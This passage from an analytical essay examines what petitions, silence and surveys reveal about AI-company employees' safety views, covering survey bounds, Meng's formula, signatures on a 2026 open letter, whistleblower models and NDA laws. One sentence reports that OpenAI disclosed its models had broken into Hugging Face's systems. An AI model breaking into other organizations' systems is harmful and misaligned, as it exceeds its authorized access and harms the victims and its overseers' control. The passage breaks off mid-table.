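The same reasoning can expose an assumption an analyst has made unknowingly. Surveys often come with weights, which count some respondents more heavily to make up for missing ones. When Horowitz and Manski applied the official weights to the employment survey, the estimate rose from 78 to 79.6 percent. They calculated that the higher figure could be correct only if 86.7 percent of the non-respondents had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the same survey were less likely to be employed than those who stayed.

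### What a large response is worth

The bounds allow the non-respondents to be as different as possible, which may be too pessimistic. It would help to know how much damage a milder difference does. In 2018 Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, published an exact formula for this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average answer of the respondents and the average for the whole population is always

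error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

The first factor, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between responding and holding the opinion in question. Meng treats it as the measure of data quality, and it is zero if concerned and unconcerned people respond at the same rate. The second factor measures data quantity. It depends on *f*, the share of the population who responded, and is zero when everyone responds. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. If everyone agreed, *σ* would be zero and one person's answer would show what the whole population thought.

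The formula requires no assumptions because it is only a rearrangement. Each person has a number *R*, which is 1 if they responded and 0 if not. The error equals the covariance of *R* with opinion, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so dividing by *f* leaves the three factors above. Like the lower bound, the formula is useful only if people's answers are true. Meng sets false answers aside as a much harder problem.

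Suppose that 30 percent of a company's staff are concerned, 10 percent of the staff respond to a survey, and the correlation *ρ* is 0.05. About 12.3 percent of concerned staff then respond, compared with 9 percent of the others. The second factor is 3 and the third is 0.46, so even this small correlation produces an error of nearly 7 percentage points, and 37 percent of respondents are concerned.

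To show how bad this is, Meng calculated an effective sample size, the number of people in a proper random sample that would give an equally accurate answer. The average squared error of a random sample of *n* people from a large population is *σ*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

*n*(effective) ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*².

When the correlation *ρ* is 0.05, 1/*ρ*² is 400. At a response rate of 10 percent, the ratio of respondents to nonrespondents is one-ninth, and multiplying the two gives about 44. At a company with 10,000 employees, 1,000 responses are therefore about as informative as 44 from employees picked at random. Raising the response rate to 50 percent would increase the 44 to 400. Halving the correlation would quadruple the number at any response rate.

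The number of responses can then be misleading. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as a random sample would report 37 percent with a margin of error of 3 points, and would confidently rule out the true figure of 30. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The problem grows with the population. In a company of 1,000, the same correlation produces an error about 1.6 times the standard error of a random sample with the same response rate, which could be mistaken for chance. In a company of 10,000, the error is five times the standard error.

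Meng's main example was the 2016 presidential election. In a large survey of voters, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, a tenth of the size assumed above. Meng calculated that with this correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. He could work out the correlation only because the election had shown the true result. It can never be calculated from respondents alone, since all of them responded. He suggested using values from past elections as a guide to the next one, but companies have no equivalent event that shows what the whole workforce thinks.

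When almost nobody speaks publicly, the correlation *ρ* can look deceptively small. In the example with 13 speakers and 12 critics, if 30 percent of the 1,000 employees were concerned, *ρ* would be about 0.16. The highest possible value in that company is 0.18, which would require all 13 speakers to be concerned. By Meng's formula, the 13 speakers would indicate the share of concerned employees less accurately than one employee chosen at random.

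### The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signers in the copy akrolsmir made on July 28, the day the letter was released. A day later thezvi gave the number as 1,224, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 by August 2. The lower bound on the number of employees who support the letter therefore rose by 190 in five days, though possibly none of them changed their mind.

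The number of signatures is a lower bound on support for what the letter says. On the letter's website, the signers describe "a real risk" that AI research carried out by AI will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They think the world may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask only for the US government's help in developing those tools. As Nolan noted, they did not ask any company to slow down now.

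Some coverage said the signers demanded more than their letter did. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) did so in its headline, and its summary said they were urging the government to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was closer to the text, describing a framework "capable of throttling" development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said explicitly that the letter was not a call to stop.

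More than a thousand people want the tools to exist, but their signatures don't establish that even one of them wants a slowdown today. In separate statements, signers disagreed about whether to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, and a third OpenAI signer opposed stopping, in statements that thezvi collected. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The comments on the website can't replace a survey of signers, because only 70 of the first 1,134 left one.

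An outsider needs a headcount to work out what share of each company signed, and the available headcounts differ. Andrew Trask's calculation used LinkedIn, which may include contractors and people who have left. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees at the end of September in its registration filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026), slightly fewer than LinkedIn had shown in July. The gap is much larger for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) relayed a March report in the Financial Times, based on two unnamed people, that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

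| Company | Signers, July 28 | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,300 (company filing, September) | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 8,000 (planned for the end of 2026) | 4.4% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 4,500 (press report, March) | 7.8% |

Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, according to the LinkedIn figures. If OpenAI still had 4,500 employees in July, Anthropic's staff were only about a third more likely to sign. The list of signers is also imperfect, because it includes a consultant to Anthropic. Meta had 62 signers on the first day, including a content producer and an engineer who works on virtual reality. The share of Meta's workforce that signed would mean little unless we knew who had heard about the letter.

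These shares are lower bounds on how many employees support the request. The upper bound is 100 percent at every company, because a petition gives people no way to vote against it, so someone who strongly disagrees looks the same as someone who was on vacation. Since every signer agrees, 2,000 signatures would be no better than 50 as a sample of opinion. By Meng's formula, the 546 signatures are as informative as one random answer if half of Anthropic's staff support the request, and as informative as four if 80 percent do.

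Sensitivity analysis gives a similar result. By LinkedIn's headcount, most of Anthropic's staff support the request if about 45 percent of the non-signers do. For OpenAI the figure is between 46 and 48 percent, depending on the headcount used. Neither level of support seems unlikely for such a mild request, but the signatures are little evidence that support is that high. Knowing how many employees the organizers approached, and how many of those declined, would at least distinguish employees who refused from those who were never asked.

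### What a signature measures

A signature records that a person was willing to endorse a particular text on a particular day, knowing some of the other names on it. All three conditions affected this letter. thezvi, who supported it, argued that its wording was the best available compromise between saying more and getting more signatures. In his view, replacing "pace" with "stop" would have lost many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security incidents, while some signers meant human extinction. If he is right, the signers were not all expressing the same belief.

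The date mattered because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One OpenAI signer commented that recent events showed a need for more resources for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. This comment is closer to a judgment of the signer's own employer than anything in the letter, but the other signers did not endorse it.

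Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies then officially endorsed it. This may have made some employees feel awkward about not signing, which could help explain why a larger share signed at Anthropic, even if the two workforces hold the same beliefs.

A letter signed by Amodei is unlikely to be an indictment of Anthropic. The text contains no complaint about any employer, and the reason it gives for government help is competition, which affects all of them. An employee has good reason to sign whether they think their own company is reckless or think it is careful and its rivals are reckless. If these two kinds of employees sign at about the same rate, the likelihood ratio for the claim that a company has a poor safety culture is close to one, however many signatures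 there are. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps make it widely known that coordination might be needed, a reason unrelated to any employer.

For the same reason, the signatures are only weak evidence in the companies' favor. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the people in charge "could just stop," and other critics suspected large companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors, as The Next Web reported. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom," so a senior signature doesn't always reflect the company's position. Even an official endorsement commits a company to very little. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing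 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. That is consistent with the letter, whose signers had written that no company could be expected to slow down alone.

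## What silence shows

About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", and most people who have worked at an AI company have never spoken publicly about it. Outsiders sometimes find this silence reassuring because they assume someone would have mentioned a serious safety problem. Whether they are right depends on how many people would know about the problem and how likely each would be to speak.

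### When nobody has said anything

Suppose 50 employees would know about a serious problem if there were one, and each would have a 2 percent chance of speaking about it publicly. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 say nothing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If there is no problem, silence is certain (ignoring false alarms). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.36, and a reader who first thought the problem 50 percent likely should lower that to about 27 percent. If each employee had a 20 percent chance of speaking, the chance of silence would be about 1 in 70,000, and silence would nearly rule the problem out.

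| People who would know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks | Reader's estimate after silence (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% | 27% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 500 | 2% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

A failed test that only five people know about could easily stay secret, even if each of them is fairly willing to talk. And if a person has a 2 percent chance of speaking within a year, a week of silence is almost no evidence that nothing went wrong.

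These figures are correct only if the employees decide independently, which they don't if all 50 share a fear of speaking. Suppose there is an even chance that the company has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 40 percent chance of speaking about a problem. The average speaking rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of silence when there is a problem rises from 1 in 70,000 to one in two. Silence then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 50 to 33 percent, and another 500 witnesses would make no difference. It should also raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the staff are afraid, from 50 to 67 percent.

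A single event that everyone hears about can cause such a fear. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Colleagues who can't tell whether that is true may all become more cautious at once.

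The simple calculation would have failed for OpenAI's exit agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 former employees may have signed a promise not to criticize the company. If each had a 1 percent chance of mentioning the agreement in public, the chance that nobody would was under 1 percent. Yet the terms stayed out of the news until May 2024. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, so everyone who signed had the same reason to keep quiet.

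### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument for the opposite conclusion, that silence is bad news. In a simple version, sellers have products that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows their product's quality and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it. If buyers assumed that products without proof were average, they would pay 50 for them. Sellers with products above 50 would then prove their quality to get a better price. The remaining products would average 25, so sellers with products above 25 would prove their quality too, and so on until only the worst seller stayed silent. Buyers who understand this can treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

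A company knows more about its workplace than outsiders do, just as a seller knows more about a product than buyers do. If the company has surveyed its staff about safety and could easily publish the results but doesn't, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the results were poor.

The argument is weaker if proof is costly. At a cost of 10, every seller with a quality below 20 does better by staying silent, so the average quality of silent sellers is 10 instead of 0. The argument is weaker still if buyers don't know whether a seller has any proof to show. If only half of the sellers have tested their products, buyers can't tell those who found a quality below about 41 and stayed silent from those who never ran a test, and they will pay about 41 for a product without proof. Similarly, a company that has published no staff survey may never have carried one out.

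An employee's silence about an organization is harder to interpret than a seller's silence about a product. Employees can lose their jobs for speaking, and outsiders seldom know which of them could have seen anything. Employees also have less reason than sellers to share good news, since a contented engineer gains little by announcing that the safety tests went well.

### Reporting under threat

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) examines what an authority can learn from reports when the accused can punish whoever made them. The model has a principal, an agent and a monitor, which in a company could be a regulator, a manager and an employee. The regulator first commits to how often it will investigate after a report and how often it will investigate without one. The manager then decides whether to misbehave, and threatens to punish the employee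 if an investigation follows. The employee sees what the manager has done and decides whether to report it. The manager sees only whether an investigation takes place, not whether the employee reported.

If the regulator investigates only after a report, an investigation proves that the employee talked. The manager can keep the employee silent by threatening a severe punishment, and never has to carry it out. If the regulator also investigates at random, the manager has to punish the employee after every investigation to keep the threat credible, even when the employee did nothing to cause it. Punishing people harms the manager too, so random investigations make intimidation less attractive.

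The table uses the payoffs from an illustration by Chassang and Padró i Miquel. The manager gains 5 from misconduct, loses 10 if an investigation catches it, and loses 20 for each unit of punishment the manager inflicts.

| Investigated after a report | Investigated without a report | What the manager does | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Misbehaves and intimidates | None |
| 100% | 2% | Misbehaves and intimidates | None |
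| 100% | 10% | Behaves | None |
| 25% | 5% | Misbehaves | Yes |
| 75% | 15% | Behaves | None |

The regulator receives no reports in four of the rows, and in two of those the manager is misbehaving. Reports stop completely in the first row, where the regulator acts on every report and leaves everyone else alone, even though that policy looks the most responsive. Investigating half of all reports and about 5.2 percent of the cases without one prevents misconduct with the fewest investigations of honest managers. Ignoring half of its reports would make a regulator look negligent, but in this example it could follow up every report and still prevent misconduct by raising the random checks to about 5.4 percent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest randomizing how the regulator records reports, as some surveys do with answers.

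Adding witnesses doesn't by itself solve the problem. In an extension of the model with several employees, if the regulator never investigates without a report, every manager who gains from misconduct commits it and nobody reports it, no matter how many employees saw it. This assumes that the manager can threaten all of them and that, if they could settle into more than one pattern of behavior, they settle into the one that suits the manager.

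The general version of the model allows for leaks, malicious reports by employees, and managers and employees with all kinds of motives. Under those conditions, any number of reports under a single policy is compatible with any rate of misconduct from 0 to 100 percent, a wider range than Manski's bounds give for most surveys.

A regulator can still learn something by raising both investigation rates in proportion. Suppose it doubles them, and the share of managers with a report against them falls from 30 to 12 percent. The ratio between the rates determines how much an investigation reveals about the employee, and so which employees a manager finds worth silencing. With that ratio unchanged, reports about a manager can change only if the manager's conduct does. At least 18 percent of managers must therefore have stopped misbehaving, so at least 18 percent were misbehaving before and at least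 18 percent are honest now. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise starting with enough random investigations that people dare to complain, then increasing both rates in proportion until complaints fall.

If the regulator increases only the random investigations, reports may jump before managers have adjusted their conduct or their threats. Provided that nobody makes malicious reports, this jump is a lower bound on the misconduct that previously went unreported.

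Something like this may have happened in Britain. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed public companies' accounts investigated only after complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began checking 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Auditors are well placed to notice bad accounts but risk losing a client if they complain, and the routine checks made it harder for a company to tell whether a complaint had prompted an investigation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this evidence only suggestive, because accounting standards across Europe were changing at the same time.

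### Waiting for someone else

Employees may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one person speaks, but speaking harms whoever does it. Suppose the harm is half as large as the benefit. With two witnesses, each speaks half the time, so the chance that neither speaks is 25 percent. With 50 witnesses, each speaks only 1.4 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 49 percent. Silence becomes weaker evidence as the number of witnesses grows, the opposite of the result in the first table, because each person is less likely to speak when there are more people to rely on.

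Some employees will speak only if others do. Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on thresholds showed how unpredictable the result can be. Suppose one of 50 witnesses would speak alone, a second would speak after one other person had, a third after two, and so on. All 50 end up speaking. If the first person resigns and signs a non-disparagement agreement, none of the other 49 speaks, although their opinions haven't changed.

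Even after someone has made a report, colleagues have to decide whether to support it. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this decision in Britain's National Health Service, where public inquiries have found the same pattern of ignored warnings for thirty years. In the model, colleagues back a report only if the problem is more severe than a cutoff:

cutoff = [*k* + *h* + *s*/(1 − *s*) × *d*] / *b*.

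Here *k* is the trouble of giving evidence, *h* is the harm a witness expects if investigators look into the witness's own conduct, and *s* is the share of colleagues who must support the report before management accepts it. A colleague who stays out of the matter is better off by *d* if management rejects the report, and *b* is the credit for supporting a report that turns out to be right. With the invented values *k* = 1, *h* = 2, *d* = 3 and *b* = 1, the cutoff is 6 if management needs half of the colleagues and 15 if it needs 80 percent.

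The formula does not include protection for the person who made the report, so such protection can produce more reports without increasing the number that management accepts. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, which would reduce *h*. The same problem could arise in an AI company if the engineers who could confirm that a test was inadequate had also helped to run it.

### OpenAI lifts its restrictions

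Making it safer to speak can help show whether employees were silent out of fear. If they were quiet because they were content, the change should have little effect, but if they were afraid, some of them should come forward. Suppose the change raises the share of concerned employees who speak from 1 to 3 percent. A company with 300 concerned employees would gain six critics on average, and one with 50 would gain one. To estimate the number of concerned employees from the number of new critics, an outsider has to know how much the speaking rate rose and that nothing else happened at the same time.

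OpenAI made a change of this kind in May 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreement. Employees who signed the agreement promised never to criticize the company, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sayidali and colleagues estimated that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the provision allowing it. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was also releasing most of them from the promise and would drop the wording from future exit papers.

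The release did not cover agreements in which the company and the employee had promised not to disparage each other. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, commented on the LessWrong post that this exception applied to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and probably to the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Some of the best-informed former employees therefore still had a contractual reason to say nothing.

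Confidentiality obligations also remained. Beth Barnes, who had signed the agreement and been released, explained in the same comments that these obligations already covered anything a person had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. Barnes could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions.

Few people announced that they were free to speak. The LessWrong post counted five, out of the 500 or more who may have signed, and said that many others were probably still bound. It asked for more announcements from people who were free, because each one would make the remaining silence more conspicuous. This is Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, and it ran into both of the usual difficulties. One former employee, whose release did not cover the clause that kept the agreement secret, asked OpenAI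 for permission before mentioning it. It was also unclear who had been bound, and the post had to remove three people from its list of prominent examples because they had never signed.

Piper had better information, and it suggested that the silence was misleading. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release later told her they were free. Many others confirmed this, and nobody contacted her to say they had been left out. If she was right, only about one released person in 100 said so publicly in the first days, even though they could do so without criticizing anyone. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been released, thought most people didn't want to be associated with a controversy and had no wish to disparage their old employer anyway. People with a serious warning may feel more pressure to speak, but one in 100 is much closer to 2 percent than to 20.

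It is harder to establish whether more people criticized OpenAI after the release. *A Right to Warn* appeared 12 days later and Saunders testified in September, but Kokotajlo, who helped organize the letter, had never accepted the clause. Leike had also spoken before the release, and *OpenAI Exodus* records his complaint that the company had given his team too few resources. No one seems to have counted the critics before and after May 23. Even a clear increase would be difficult to attribute to the release, because that month's news coverage and resignations gave people other reasons to speak.

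### Laws that limit non-disclosure agreements

Changes in state law provide a better test, because they affected many companies at once and left others unaffected for comparison. California and New Jersey in 2019 and Illinois in 2020 stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to conceal unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines what happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers.

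Ratings in those states might have changed anyway, so Sockin and colleagues compared industries that use NDAs heavily with industries that use them less. They then checked whether the gap between them had changed more in the three states than elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose ratings in California fell by 0.3 stars in heavy-NDA industries and 0.1 in the others, a difference of 0.2. If the difference in states without a new law was 0.05, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of 0.15 stars. The method requires industries to differ in their use of NDAs, and the share of workers bound by one ranges from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

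The final results appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the average rating fell by about 6 percent and that mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. The negative section of the reviews grew by about 8 percent, while the positive section stayed the same length. Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ones, so the earlier silence had inflated the ratings of the worst employers most.

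The laws also changed who spoke. In the 2022 version of the study, most of the effect came from people writing their first review. Reviewers were 20 percent less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Sockin and colleagues think people were reporting experiences they would previously have kept to themselves, rather than worse treatment, since the laws gave employers less reason to behave badly. They attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effect to news coverage of NDAs, so some people may have spoken because of that coverage and not because the law protected them.

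Other studies found similar effects outside Glassdoor. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened NDAs, press coverage of companies increased and became more negative, mainly for companies with many employees and a high media profile. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which restricting NDAs led to many more workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

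These results are good evidence that contracts had been suppressing criticism at ordinary American companies, but they may not apply to AI safety. The three laws protect statements about unlawful conduct, and an AI company can take serious risks without breaking any law. Staying anonymous is also harder for one of the few people who know about a particular model than for a Glassdoor reviewer with thousands of colleagues.

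### Protection for AI staff in 2026

AI employees in 2026 had more protection than the signers of the 2024 letter had, mainly when they reported concerns to a regulator or inside the company. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published one soon afterward, but AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, found that four of the six major AI companies still had not.

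Whistleblowing policies differ in what they cover. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been violated, while xAI's covered only violations of laws and regulations. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators or within the company. Its January 2026 policy statement describes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. The statement also bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the policy for routing complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

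American law leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that no single federal law protects whistleblowers, and that the protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who believes that a launch schedule leaves too little time for testing would struggle to meet that threshold. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed who is eligible for protection.

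The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals were still pending in August. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) pointed out in November that protection in the United States still depends on whom a worker tells.

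Most of these measures make it safer to tell a regulator or a manager, so they don't make public silence much more reassuring. They could even make it less informative, because people who would once have gone to a newspaper may now use a channel that outsiders can't see. Transformer's reporter found that whistleblowers usually approached the media only after official channels had failed them. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not committed to doing this by late 2025. The numbers would be useful, but under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a low number isn't necessarily good news.

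The model also applies to New York. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how the state's attorney general invited AI workers in September 2026 to report such practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. If the office investigated only companies that were the subject of complaints, managers could infer from any investigation that someone had complained. In a team of five, anonymity would then offer little protection. Routine inspections of companies that nobody has complained about would protect those employees better and make a lack of complaints easier to interpret.

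## How to learn what silent and current staff think

An outsider who can't tell what silence means can ask the silent people directly by surveying a random sample of employees. Their opinions don't affect who is picked, so the sample has the same proportions of worried and contented staff as the company, apart from chance variation. Selection bias can return if some of the people chosen don't reply, and those who do reply may not say what they think.

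### Drawing the sample

A random sample requires a list of everyone who could be picked. With a complete list, the sample can be small. If a researcher picks 400 of a company's 10,000 employees at random, all of them answer and 120 say they are concerned, the estimate is 30 percent with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. By Meng's formula, an estimate from 1,000 volunteers at that company could be no more accurate than one from 44 people picked at random. Adding people who left recently to the list also guards against survivorship bias.

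Outsiders seldom have a staff list, so they have to build a substitute. They could start from LinkedIn, but cautious employees may not have a profile there. They could also contact people who have published conference papers, as the research group AI Impacts did for a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers. The typical answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster, according to Fortune. However, a list drawn from papers represents a profession rather than a company, and it leaves out everyone who doesn't publish.

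The employer has the best list of staff, but employees may not trust their employer with their answers. The company can instead give the list to an outside body, which draws the sample, asks the questions and keeps the individual answers to itself. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, describe such a survey at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated their staff. A research institute at BRAC University telephoned workers from two of the factories outside working hours and let them choose a time when they could talk in private. The interviewers told them that management would see only combined results.

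Boudreau and colleagues took the names from the factories' staff lists. They limited the survey to 112 teams with at least 15 members, which left 5,948 of the 7,727 workers eligible. The interviewers tried to recruit 3,578 of them and completed 2,245 interviews, a response rate of 63 percent. If we assume nothing about the other 37 percent, the worst-case bounds on the share of workers who would give any particular answer would be 37 percentage points wide.

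The reasons for the missing interviews make such extreme errors unlikely. In about three-quarters of the missing interviews, the interviewers never reached the worker, probably because the company had an old phone number. Of the workers they did reach, 96 percent agreed to take part. A refusal might be related to how a supervisor behaves, but an old phone number probably has little to do with it. Boudreau and colleagues also considered whether abusive supervisors had pressured people not to participate. If so, teams with more harassment should have had lower response rates, but the correlations were mostly close to zero. There was a weak sign of this pattern only for threats.

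### Checking whether the missing people differ

The most direct way to learn about people who didn't answer is to try much harder to reach a few of them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau worked out the method in 1946. Suppose 240 of 400 sampled employees reply to an email, and 60 of them (25 percent) are concerned. The researcher picks 40 of the other 160 at random and keeps calling until all 40 have answered. If 20 of these are concerned, that suggests 80 of the 160 are, and the estimate for the whole workforce rises from 25 to 35 percent. The margin of error is about 7 points, because 40 people represent all 160. If only 20 of the 40 ever answer, the views of a fifth of the workforce are still unknown.

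A cheaper method is to send reminders and compare the people who reply before and after them. Suppose 30 percent of the sample reply at once, and 20 percent of those are concerned. A reminder brings in another 20 percent of the sample, of whom 30 percent are concerned. Overall, 24 percent of respondents are concerned, but concern seems to increase with reluctance to answer. If employees are ranked from most to least willing to answer, the midpoint of the first group is at 15 percent, the midpoint of the second is at 40 percent, and the midpoint of those who never reply is at 75 percent. Concern rose by 10 points between the first two midpoints, so if it keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 44 percent among those who never reply. The estimate for the whole workforce is then 34 percent.

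*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a correction that extrapolates the trend between early and late respondents to people who never respond. It needs no data beyond the respondents' own answers and no unusual survey design. But the result depends on the trend continuing. If the late respondents had been on vacation, we would learn little from them about colleagues who deleted the invitation because they feared surveillance.

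Payments allow a better test because the researcher can assign them at random. Suppose half of the invited employees are offered nothing, and 40 percent of them respond, of whom 20 percent are concerned. The other half are offered $100, and 60 percent respond, of whom 26 percent are concerned. For every 100 people invited, the payment added 20 respondents, 7.6 of them concerned, so 38 percent of the people who responded only because they were paid were concerned. The same arithmetic applies to the HIV interviewers who differed in persuasiveness. If the two halves had given the same answers, the researcher would have found no sign of bias, although the 40 percent who turned down $100 could still differ from those who responded.

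To find out how well such methods work, a researcher needs to know the truth about people who didn't respond. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) had this information for a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they could link everyone invited to government records. The survey also offered randomly assigned payments. Participants and nonparticipants had very different experiences in the labor market, which the survey answers alone would not have shown, and correcting for people's visible characteristics did not remove the bias.

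Dutz and colleagues then tried several ways of correcting the results and compared each with the truth. The best was a model in which people differ in two hidden ways, such as whether they notice the invitation and whether they would accept it. Its ranges were narrower and closer to the truth than those of the other methods. In a company, an engineer who missed the email may be much like the engineers who answered it, while one who read it and decided it was too risky probably isn't. A survey of opinions could use the same design but couldn't check its answers this way, because employment records don't show whether an engineer trusts the company's safety tests.

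When employees are paid for answering, whoever sends the money has to know who answered. Sending the payment with the invitation avoids this problem, as does leaving the payments to the outside body that runs the survey.

Even when every employee responds, their answers may not be candid. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) reports on a global consulting firm where employees rated topics in a questionnaire and then discussed them with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as favorable, the employee gave a favorable rating and then raised a substantial concern. A company that collected only the ratings would have missed these concerns. Employees also softened what they said and avoided assigning blame, and how carefully they did so depended on whether they thought the process was legitimate.

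### Hard garbling

A promise of confidentiality may not reassure someone who thinks the records could leak. Garbling, or recording some answers at random, reduces the harm a leak could do. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a version in which respondents randomize their own answers. For example, a respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it shows one or two, and otherwise answers truthfully, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the die.

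Frightened respondents can still ignore the die and say "no." Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chuang and others that found respondents often did this. As more people do this, a "yes" becomes more incriminating, and those who still follow the instructions lose their protection. A supervisor could also order the whole team to say "no" whatever the die shows.

With hard garbling, the survey software does the randomizing. It records every "yes" as "yes," but changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes." The respondent knows this will happen and can't prevent it. The table shows the result for 1,000 employees when 200 answer "yes" and the software changes a fifth of the "no" answers.

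| Employee's answer | Employees | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 200 | 0 |
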